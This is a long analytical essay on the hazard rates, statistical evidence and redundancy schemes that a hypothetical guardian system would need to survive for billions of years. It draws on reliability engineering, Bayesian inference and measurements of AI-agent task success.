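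On balance, the case for a finite future is stronger. Dyson's scheme fails if the cosmological constant is positive, and the universe ends if it is negative. The scheme's best chance is a constant of exactly zero, and even then it would need a solution to the alarm-clock problem. Still, Krauss and Starkman estimate that physics would allow a civilisation to last more than 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years. Meeting a 10% risk budget over such spans would take a constant hazard of about 10⁻⁴⁹ to 10⁻⁹⁹ per century. Nobody could plausibly build a guardian that safe at the outset, so its risk would have to fall over time.

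### How fast a high starting risk must fall

Suppose that the hazard rate starts at h₀ per century and falls exponentially, halving every T centuries. Added up over an endless future, the total hazard is h₀T/ln 2. Keeping it within the allowed total B requires

T ≤ B ln 2 / h₀

With a starting hazard of 1% per century and a 10% budget, the half-life T can be at most about 7 centuries. Ord's example, in which a 1% risk falls by a tenth each century, has a half-life of 6.6 centuries, just within this limit. The limit is inversely proportional to the starting hazard, so a guardian that starts at 10% per century must halve its risk about every 70 years, and one that starts at 0.1% about every 7,000 years.

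A finite future barely relaxes this limit unless the starting hazard is close to the constant rate that the budget allows. For the guardian that starts at 1%, nearly all of the danger comes in the first few thousand years, so the limit is practically the same whether the future lasts a million years or for ever. A hazard that starts at only twice the constant rate allowed over a million years can have a half-life of about 4,300 centuries if the future ends then, compared with about 3,500 if it never ends.

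If the future is finite, the risk can eventually stop falling. Suppose that a guardian starts with a risk of 1% per century, has to last a billion years, and is allowed a total hazard of 0.1. If half of that hazard is allotted to the period when the risk is falling and half to a constant rate afterwards, the risk has to halve about every 3.5 centuries until it reaches 5 × 10⁻⁹ per century. That takes 21 halvings, or about 7,300 years, after which the risk can stay at that level.

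For a future of a hundred trillion years, the constant rate would have to be 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which takes 37 or 38 halvings, or about 13,000 years. A future 100,000 times longer therefore adds less than 6,000 years to the period of improvement. But it may not be possible to keep halving the risk on schedule until it is that low.

### Two paths that separate only in the very long run

Two guardians can seem equally safe over any period that matters in practice, even if only one has a chance of lasting for ever. For example, if one guardian's hazard rate in century t is 0.01/t and the other's is 0.01/t^1.01, only the second can last for ever, because only its total hazard is finite.

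| Span | Survival probability with 0.01/t | With 0.01/t^1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A million years | 91% | 91% |
| A billion years | 85% | 86% |
| A hundred trillion years | 75% | 78% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ years | 10% | 41% |
| For ever | 0% | 37% |

When the last stars go cold, the two guardians' chances differ by only three percentage points. Most of the eventual gap appears much later, and Falcke and colleagues calculate that by then there may be no matter left to build a guardian from. Which of the two paths the guardian is on hardly matters for planning over the next billion years.

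Ranking guardians by their chance of lasting forever can put them in the wrong order. A guardian with a constant hazard of 10⁻¹⁶ per century is certain to fail in an endless future, while the one whose hazard falls as 0.01/t^1.01 has a 37% chance of never failing. Over a hundred trillion years, however, the first has a 99.99% chance of surviving and the second only 78%. If the future ends then, the first guardian is by far the better choice.

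The verdict for infinite time matters more if the future might be endless, but how much more depends on what one is trying to maximise. If there is a 1% chance that the future has no end, that possibility can change a guardian's overall chance of lasting to the end by at most one percentage point. But for someone maximising the expected number of centuries protected, that 1% would outweigh everything else, because the expected number is infinite on the path 0.01/t^1.01. On that view, even a tiny chance of endless survival would justify a much higher risk of failure in the next billion years.

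## What a record without failure can show about future risk

Anyone relying on a real guardian would have to estimate its hazard rate, and might not know whether it is 1% or one in a billion per century. This uncertainty changes the calculation of the cumulative failure probability.

### Averaging over possible hazard rates

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer considers two possibilities equally likely: the guardian has a constant hazard rate of 1% per century, or a constant rate of 10⁻⁹. Over a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the dangerous kind of guardian is practically certain to fail and the safe kind has a 99% chance of surviving. The overall chance of survival is the average of the two:

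½ × 0.99^(10⁷) + ½ × (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁷) ≈ 0 + 49.5%

Averaging the hazard rates before calculating survival gives a very different answer. The average rate is about 0.5% per century, which would give the guardian a chance of roughly 1 in 10²¹⁷⁶⁹ of lasting a billion years. That calculation would be correct if a new coin toss each century decided whether the guardian was dangerous or safe. Here there is only one toss, at the start, so there is a 50% chance that the guardian is safe in every century.

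As with the possible hidden flaw described earlier, each century without a failure makes the dangerous kind less likely and so lowers the observer's estimate of the hazard.

| Centuries without failure | Credence that the rate is 1% | Inferred hazard for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

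The inferred hazard falls by a factor of almost 5 million, although neither kind of guardian becomes safer. Demographers see the same effect in death rates. Vaupel and Yashin showed in 1985 that a population's death rate can fall with age even if each member's risk is constant, because the frailest die first (recounted in *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy*, 2026). *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) also uses a mixture of two constant rates to predict how long search-engine queries stay popular.

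The difference between a guardian improving and an observer only learning about it matters in practice. If someone replaces a guardian that has lasted 1,000 centuries with a new one of unknown kind, the inferred hazard rises back to 0.5%, because the record was about the old guardian.

### Weitzman's result on discount rates

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in discount rates, the percentages by which economists mark down benefits for each year of delay. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he treated the right rate as unknown and averaged the present value of a future benefit over the candidate rates. High rates shrink distant benefits to almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the lowest rate, weighted by the constant probability that it is the right one. The effective discount rate therefore falls towards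 the lowest candidate as the delay grows.

When economists discount future benefits for the chance that nobody will be alive to receive them, the discount rate is a hazard rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, discusses Nicholas Stern's estimate of 0.1% per year, which Yew-Kwang Ng considered at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.4%. A constant rate of 0.017% per year would produce the 18%, and it is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

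Weitzman's result caused a long dispute among economists. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging the future value of an investment, instead of its present value, makes the effective rate rise towards the highest candidate. Survival doesn't raise this question of what to average, because the probability of surviving is by definition the credence-weighted average of the survival probabilities under each candidate hazard.

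Uncertainty makes a long future more likely than the average hazard suggests, but it does not by itself make an endless one possible. Suppose that the unknown constant hazard follows a gamma distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a positive rate. With shape a and mean a/b, the chance of surviving t centuries is

S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

and the inferred hazard is a/(b + t). With a = 1 and b = 100, the mean hazard is 1% per century. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 1%, compared with 2 in 10⁴⁴ if the hazard were known to be 1%. Over a billion years it is about 1 in 100,000, and over an endless future it is zero. The inferred hazard eventually follows the path c/t, which falls too slowly for the total to be finite.

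If the hazard is constant, a guardian can last forever only if the hazard is exactly zero, so the chance of it lasting forever equals the observer's credence in a zero hazard. A gamma distribution gives a zero hazard no probability, which implies that the guardian will eventually fail. An observer who thinks no guardian could be perfectly safe, but who still sees some chance of it lasting forever, needs to give some credence to a hazard that falls fast enough for its total over all time to be finite.

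### Shulman's objection and Thorstad's answer

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has used this kind of reasoning against models that assume a constant existential risk. One such model was used to assess the value of halving a 50% risk of extinction per century. Shulman replied that a constant 50% risk gives humanity about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ chance of lasting a million years, and that even a 25% risk gives it only about 1 in 10¹²⁵⁰. He considered these figures absurd and blamed them on treating the constant rate as if it were known with certainty.

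In a separate exchange, Shulman argued that civilisation has a better than even chance of reaching a stable state with very little risk, where AI systems could, for example, enforce the same treaties for billions of years. If so, humanity's expected lifespan is at least half of what it would be if that state were guaranteed. He said a critic would have to be more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach such a state to conclude that the expected future is short.

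Shulman roughly guessed that the remaining risk in that state was 1 in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. If that rate were constant, the chance of lasting a million years would be 99%, but the chance of lasting a billion would be only about 1 in 22,000. His argument can still work for a billion years only if there is a fair chance that the true rate is much lower than he guessed.

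Thorstad responded to a similar objection from a reader who preferred a two-stage model, in which a dangerous period is followed by some chance of long survival. He said a constant rate can serve as a rough average if risk varies little between centuries. He added that if most of the risk comes early, using the average overstates the future's value, because an early catastrophe destroys more of the future. He also insisted that people must argue for a model and not just assign it a probability. In his view, anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why, given that technology drives risk and is advancing rapidly.

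Shulman is right about the arithmetic, but the result depends almost entirely on the credence in the safe kind of guardian. In the example with two kinds, a credence of 50% gives a 49.5% chance of surviving a billion years, and a credence of one in a million gives a chance of about one in a million. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. That is a reason to avoid extreme credences about humanity, but it is weak evidence that any particular guardian has a low hazard.

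### What a clean record implies

A long record without failure seems the most obvious evidence that a guardian is safe. Suppose that it has a constant but unknown probability p of failing in each century, and that the observer initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After T centuries without failure, values of p near zero have become more credible in proportion to (1 − p)^T. Averaging over them gives a risk for the next century of

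1/(T + 2)

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. After T centuries without failure, the chance of lasting another n centuries is (T + 1)/(T + n + 1), so the chance of lasting another T centuries is just over one half. A guardian that has gone a million years without failure has about an even chance of lasting a second million. To be 90% confident that it will last the next billion years, the observer would need a record of about 9 billion years without failure.

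Another calculation does not assume that all values of p are equally likely. If the hazard rate is h per century, the chance of T centuries without failure is about e^(−hT), which is below 5% whenever h is above 3/T, so 3/T is a 95% upper confidence bound on the hazard after T clean centuries. For this bound to limit the risk over a future period to 10%, the clean record has to be about 28 times as long as that period. A future period of a billion years would require a clean record of about 28 billion years, roughly twice the age of the universe.

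Both figures fall only in proportion to 1/T, and the sum of 1/T over infinitely many centuries is infinite. The rule of succession gives hazard rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the same as those of the hypothetical guardian whose chance of surviving n centuries was 1/(n + 1). Even if the guardian never fails, an observer who starts with the uniform assumption will always conclude that it will certainly fail eventually.

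Lindy's law leads to the same conclusion. It is a rule of thumb that the expected remaining life of something that doesn't wear out is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of lifetimes that this implies. If the expected remaining life equals the current age, the hazard rate at age t is 2/t and the chance of reaching twice the current age is one in four.

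The uniform assumption is far from neutral, however, because it puts the chance of lasting a billion years at 1 in 10 million before the first century begins. Suppose an observer instead assigns a 1% probability to the guardian being perfectly safe and spreads the other 99% uniformly. After 1,000 centuries without failure, that 1% grows to 91%. The inferred hazard then falls roughly as 1/T², where T is the length of the record, so the total hazard over all future time is finite.

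A guardian with a constant hazard of 10⁻⁹ per century would be almost as likely to have a clean record so far as one with zero hazard, but it would be certain to fail eventually. Only the observer's starting assumptions can rule out such a small hazard. A clean record can therefore establish lasting security only when combined with an independent reason to think that the hazard is zero or keeps falling.

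### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Engineers met this problem when software began to control aircraft. Civil aviation usually aims to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure to 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/T bound, showing that software meets this target with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

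The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the usual shortcuts don't avoid the need for impossibly long tests. Models that extrapolate from the removal of successive bugs still require such tests to reach such low failure rates. Combining several separately written programs helps only if they rarely fail together, and showing that joint failures are rare enough takes just as much testing.

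Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian probability in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that, with no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failure has about an even chance of running for as long again. Engineers do have other evidence, such as a program's design and the record of similar products. But a short test can leave them confident of extreme reliability only if they were nearly that confident beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the other evidence could justify so much confidence before the test.

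A guardian would have to meet a standard about 80,000 times stricter than the aviation target. Over a billion years, a 10% budget allows a hazard of about 10⁻⁸ per century, or roughly 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. Aircraft engineers can test under conditions like those of a real flight, but nobody could reproduce the unfamiliar threats of the next billion years in advance. Mathematical proof might show that a guardian's software meets its specification, but the guardian could still fail if the specification is wrong.

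### AI agents as a measured case

Tests of current AI systems show how hard it is to estimate a hazard rate from data, even when there are many failures. METR, a research non-profit, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long skilled humans take on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a human.

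In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, possibly because tasks consist of many steps and failing any one ruins the whole task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's constant-risk model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which was close given the noise.

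Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from the same company, Anthropic, fits Ord's model much less well. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon was very wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but the shortfall suggests that success declines more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts.

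One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k) and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model tested, with recent models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because its estimated k was similar to other agents', but the gap between its two horizons suggested a lower value, closer to the human one.

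Even if this explanation were right, a guardian that behaved this way would be certain to fail in an endless future. With k = 0.6, the hazard falls as 1/t^0.4 and the total hazard grows as t^0.6, without limit. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, has a hazard that eventually falls as c/t, which is also too slowly to keep the total finite.

The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If each task has its own constant hazard, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be those with a low hazard, so the combined data will show a falling hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of constant hazards could produce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, so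 mixed difficulty could account for the whole gap. The same curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

There is direct evidence that difficulty varies a great deal. METR reports that, of tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that repeated attempts by one AI at one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the AI and the length of the task.

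Repeated attempts can also help to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same hazard. Across all tasks, the chance of succeeding twice at the same one-hour task should therefore equal the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success should be longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, it should be shorter.

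Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. In the older data, the results for all five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The newer results were less consistent, and that evidence disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that a long task resembles a short one continued, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

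An experiment that directly varied task length lends some support to constant hazards. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 attempts by language-model agents at generated tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure at each step fitted best among the three curves considered. The rate of decline depended strongly on the type of task, so a collection of such tasks would show a falling hazard overall even if each had a constant one. However, the tasks were artificial, and the other eight combinations better fitted a curve in which success holds up until a critical length and then collapses.

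More recent measurements narrow the gap for Opus 4.5 but don't close it. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and doubled the number of tasks that take humans at least 8 hours. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes. At that length, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 103 minutes. A commenter on Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gave METR's new 80% figure as 42 minutes, though he wasn't certain that it referred to Opus 4.5. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would still leave the predicted 80% horizon at about 82 minutes.

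The data provide much less evidence about the high success rates that matter most for a guardian. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A guardian would need a failure rate far below 1%, and it would have only one history. Without repeated runs, observers couldn't tell whether its risk was falling or it had been one of the safer kinds from the start.

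## How redundancy and error correction make failure exponentially rarer

Redundancy can give a reason, independent of any clean record, to expect the hazard to stay low or keep falling. If a guardian keeps several copies of everything it needs and promptly replaces damaged ones, it suffers a permanent loss only when several copies fail at about the same time. As long as the copies fail independently, each extra copy multiplies the chance of such a loss by a small fraction.

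### Voting, repair and codes

Suppose that a computer stores a bit (a single 0 or 1) three times, and that each copy has a probability p of flipping to the wrong value. A majority vote among the copies gives the wrong answer only if two or three of them have flipped. The probability of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three copies each err independently 1% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies the vote is wrong about 0.001% of the time, and with seven about 0.00003%, so each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly 30 times rarer. Voting helps only if each copy errs less than half the time. Above that rate, the majority is wrong more often than a single copy.

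A vote is necessary only when nobody can tell which copies are wrong. If a fire destroys one of three data centres, the damage is obvious and one surviving copy is enough to rebuild the others. If each copy is lost independently with probability p, the chance of losing all N at once is pᴺ, so at p = 1% every extra copy makes total loss 100 times rarer.

Keeping several copies of a system only delays its loss unless failed copies are replaced. Suppose that each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed per century. If nobody replaces lost copies, the chance that all three are gone after 100 centuries is about 25%. If someone replaces them at the end of every century, all three have to fail in the same century, and the chance of that within 100 centuries is about 0.01%. Gács (1986) made the same point about computers, where stored information decays unless something actively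 maintains it.

Error-correcting codes protect data with less storage than full copies need. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four data bits, a, b, c and d. The first check bit records whether the number of 1s among a, b and d is odd or even, the second does the same for a, c and d, and the third for b, c and d. If bit a flips, the two checks that include it fail and the other passes. Each of the seven bits produces a different pattern of failed checks, so the computer can identify any single flipped bit and flip it back. The code takes 1.75 times the original storage, compared with 3 times for three full copies, but it can't correct two flips in the same group of seven.

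Longer error-correcting codes work better. *AGI and Lock-in* explains that, by the noisy-channel theorem of information theory, using a small constant multiple of the original storage can make the probability of error arbitrarily low, provided that the message is long enough and the errors are sufficiently independent. The theorem doesn't provide a way to construct such codes, but the best existing ones come close to its limit.

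### Storing a petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that digital error correction could preserve an institution's values for billions of years. When a reader asked how much storage this would take, its lead author, Lukas Finnveden, worked out the answer for one petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. He used a published error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. In his scheme, the computer stores each bit N times and resets all N copies to their majority value once a day.

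A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. A single unprotected copy would flip about 5.5 times on average in that time, so its chance of never flipping is e^(−5.5), or 0.4%. With three copies, an error requires two flips in the same group on the same day. There are three ways to choose the pair, so the daily probability is

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻²²

With five copies, an error requires three flips on the same day. There are 10 ways to choose three copies from five, so the daily probability per bit is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days, and then by the number of bits, gives the results below. The row for seven copies extends Finnveden's calculation.

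| Copies of each bit | Chance of an error in a given bit over a billion years | Expected number of wrong bits in the petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | nearly all bits flip at least once |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 6.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Five copies therefore give the whole petabyte about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without a single error.

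Protecting data against larger accidents, such as an earthquake that wrecks a data centre, requires copies in different places. Finnveden assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day and each replaced within a day if lost. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 0.001⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years (3.65 × 10¹¹ days), the total chance of such a loss is about 0.000365, so the chance that at least one site always survives is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

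Survival depends heavily on both the number of sites and the speed of repair. With four sites, the chance of surviving a billion years would fall to about 69%. With three, all the sites would fail together on about 365 days over the same period. If replacing a site took ten days instead of one, each site would have about a 1% chance of loss per ten-day round, and a group of five would have only about a 3% chance of surviving a billion years.

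A longer future, however, requires little extra storage. With the same error rates, seven copies at each of seven sites, or 49 times the storage of a single copy, would be enough for a hundred trillion years. That is less than twice the storage needed for a billion years, a period 100,000 times shorter.

These figures assume that a working civilisation, or the guardian itself, keeps supplying electricity and new hardware, and they ignore errors in the voting. Storage is unlikely to be a serious burden, because a guardian would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the specification of its goals.

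### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

A guardian also has to compute, and the circuits that take the votes can fail too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could be reliable if each of its parts gave the wrong output with a fixed probability ε every time it operated. In a long chain of such parts, errors would accumulate until the result was unrelated to the input.

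One remedy is to run three identical machines and feed their outputs into a part that takes the majority. If each input to this part is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, its own output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second term is small when η is small, so a vote can remove more error than the voting part introduces. If ε is below 1/6, the error rate settles slightly above ε, however many times the machine repeats the process. With ε = 8%, it settles at around 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards one half, where the output is no better than a coin toss.

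With this remedy, the final output always comes from a single part, so it can never be more reliable than that part. The number of parts also roughly triples with every additional step in the longest chain, which quickly becomes impractical.

Von Neumann avoided both problems with a method he called multiplexing. Each bit travels on a bundle of N wires instead of one. The machine reads the bundle as a 1 if at least 93% of the wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. An operation on two bundles then takes place in two stages:

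1. N separate parts each perform the operation on one wire from each bundle. The output bundle can contain about as many wrong wires as the two input bundles together.
2. A restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which pushes the bundle back towards agreement. With majority votes in groups of three, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong comes out with about 2.8% wrong, apart from new errors made by the voting parts.

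The shuffling keeps wires with a shared source out of the same vote, since they would tend to carry the same error. A bundle then malfunctions only if a substantial fraction of its wires carry errors at once, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the bundle grows.

For his detailed estimates, von Neumann built everything from one type of part, which outputs a 0 only if both its inputs are 1. With these parts, the method works only if ε is below about 1.07%. At ε = 0.5%, he estimated the probability of a malfunction per operation as follows:

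| Wires per bundle | Probability of malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An editor later recalculated these values from von Neumann's formula and found probabilities up to about five times higher, but the pattern is the same.

Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds. To average one error every 8 hours, the computer could make only one error in about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, which requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. By the same formula, averaging one error in a billion years would require bundles of about 28,000 wires, so doubling the hardware makes the average error-free period about a trillion times longer.

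The hardware needed for each operation therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations. If a computation takes w operations on perfect hardware, the protected version takes a number proportional to w log w. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) likewise states that a circuit of N gates has a protected version whose size grows no faster than N log N. The last gate, which delivers the answer, can still fail, so the output is wrong with a probability of order ε unless the answer stays on a bundle.

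Bundles of 14,000 wires would be very expensive, and *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016) lists the large size of such codes as one reason the method is impractical. But von Neumann assumed parts that fail once in 200 operations. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, ordinary hardware is already so reliable that engineers rarely use error correction for computation, except in some especially important applications.

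### A million steps without an error

Voting can also make language models more reliable, even though their errors come from faulty reasoning rather than faulty hardware. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the experiment allowed no mistakes.

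The system split the task into single moves and made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each one. Every call contained a fixed strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. For each move, the system kept collecting replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away badly formatted replies and replies longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words), because both were signs of confused reasoning.

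If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For replies of normal length, Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that tried each move only once would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of completing the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

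According to the formula, the required lead must grow with ln s to keep the same overall chance of success on a task of s steps, so the expected number of calls grows as s ln s, as in von Neumann's construction. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the lead by one vote is enough for a task about 1,000 times longer. This scaling is a theoretical result, since the experiment included only one full run of a million steps. The task had to be split so finely because, by the same calculation, the expected amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, as long replies rarely match exactly.

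Several features of the puzzle made it well suited to this method:

- The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each move had one correct answer, and the system could count votes by looking for exact matches.
- The current position and the previous move contained everything the model needed to know about the past.
- The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.
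- Errors were mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

Even here, the votes were not fully independent. One move took 18 votes to settle, and in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of these double errors.

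A simple computer program could also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to test whether models can follow instructions for a very long time, and they leave open which important problems can be split into such small steps. In preliminary experiments, a version that also split up the task by itself did well at multiplying five- and six-digit numbers. A guardian would have to decide how to respond to threats nobody has seen before. If most of its copies misjudged such a threat, voting would make the wrong decision more certain.

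### How many copies an endless future needs

Any fixed number of copies with a constant risk of loss leaves a hazard floor, since there is always the same small chance that all of them fail in one period. To have a chance of lasting for ever, a guardian with such copies has to keep adding more. Eubanks considers someone who stores data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and rebuilds any drive that fails. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing every year, the data survive for ever with probability

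(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 28.9%

Almost all of the danger comes at the start. The chance that the data survives falls to 50% after one year and about 31% after four, then hardly falls any further. Someone who began with ten drives and added one a year would have about a 99.8% chance of keeping the data forever, even with drives this unreliable.

Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number of copies can grow far more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time. Let μ be the chance that a given copy is lost in a century, and suppose that the guardian replaces lost copies at the end of each century. It starts with one copy and adds another each time its age is multiplied by g. The number of copies in century t is then

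N(t) = 1 + log t/log g

and the chance of losing them all in that century is

μ^N(t) = μ × t^(−s), where s = ln(1/μ)/ln g

This is the path c/tˢ, whose total is finite exactly when s is above 1, which happens when g is less than 1/μ. The number of copies has to be whole, but rounding down removes less than one copy, so it raises the hazard by less than a factor of 1/μ and cannot make a finite total infinite.

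If μ is 1%, for example, g must be below 100. A guardian with g = 10 has one copy for the first nine centuries, two from century 10, three from century 100 and so on. The single copy contributes a hazard of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The 90 centuries with two copies contribute 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009, and each later stage contributes a tenth as much as the one before. The total hazard is 0.1, so the chance of lasting forever is about 90%. When the last stars go cold, a trillion centuries from now, this guardian needs only 13 copies.

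Logarithmic growth fails if g is 1/μ or more. At g = 100, the guardian has one copy for 99 centuries, which contributes a hazard of 0.99. It then has two copies for 9,900 centuries, which contributes another 0.99. Every later stage adds the same amount, so the total is infinite. At g = 99 the total is finite, but it is about 98, so the chance of lasting forever is less than 1 in 10⁴². The guardian should therefore add copies considerably faster than the theorem requires.

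### How fast copies must multiply, and how many can exist

Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for how fast the copies have to reproduce appears to contain a slip. They say that a proportion μ of the copies is destroyed in each period, and require that R × μ × log n = log(n + 1), where R is the rate of copying and n is the number of the period. But only surviving copies can reproduce, so the equation should contain 1 − μ instead of μ. The rate of copying then approaches 1/(1 − μ) instead of 1/μ. If 1% of copies are lost per century, each survivor has to turn into about 1.01 copies on average, while the published formula would require 100. The slip doesn't affect the theorem, and correcting it lowers the required rate of copying whenever μ is below one half.

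Physics limits how many copies there can be. Nothing travels faster than light, so the copies must fit inside a sphere whose radius grows at most in proportion to time. Because each copy needs some matter and energy, the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time, which is still far faster than the logarithmic growth required. The accelerating expansion of the universe is a stricter limit, because it eventually stops the growth.

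Once the number of copies stops growing, the hazard stops falling, but by then it can be very low. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% risk of being lost in a given century, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Even a guardian that had to last until the neutron stars evaporate, at most about 10⁶⁸ years from now, would need only 67 copies on the schedule with g = 10.

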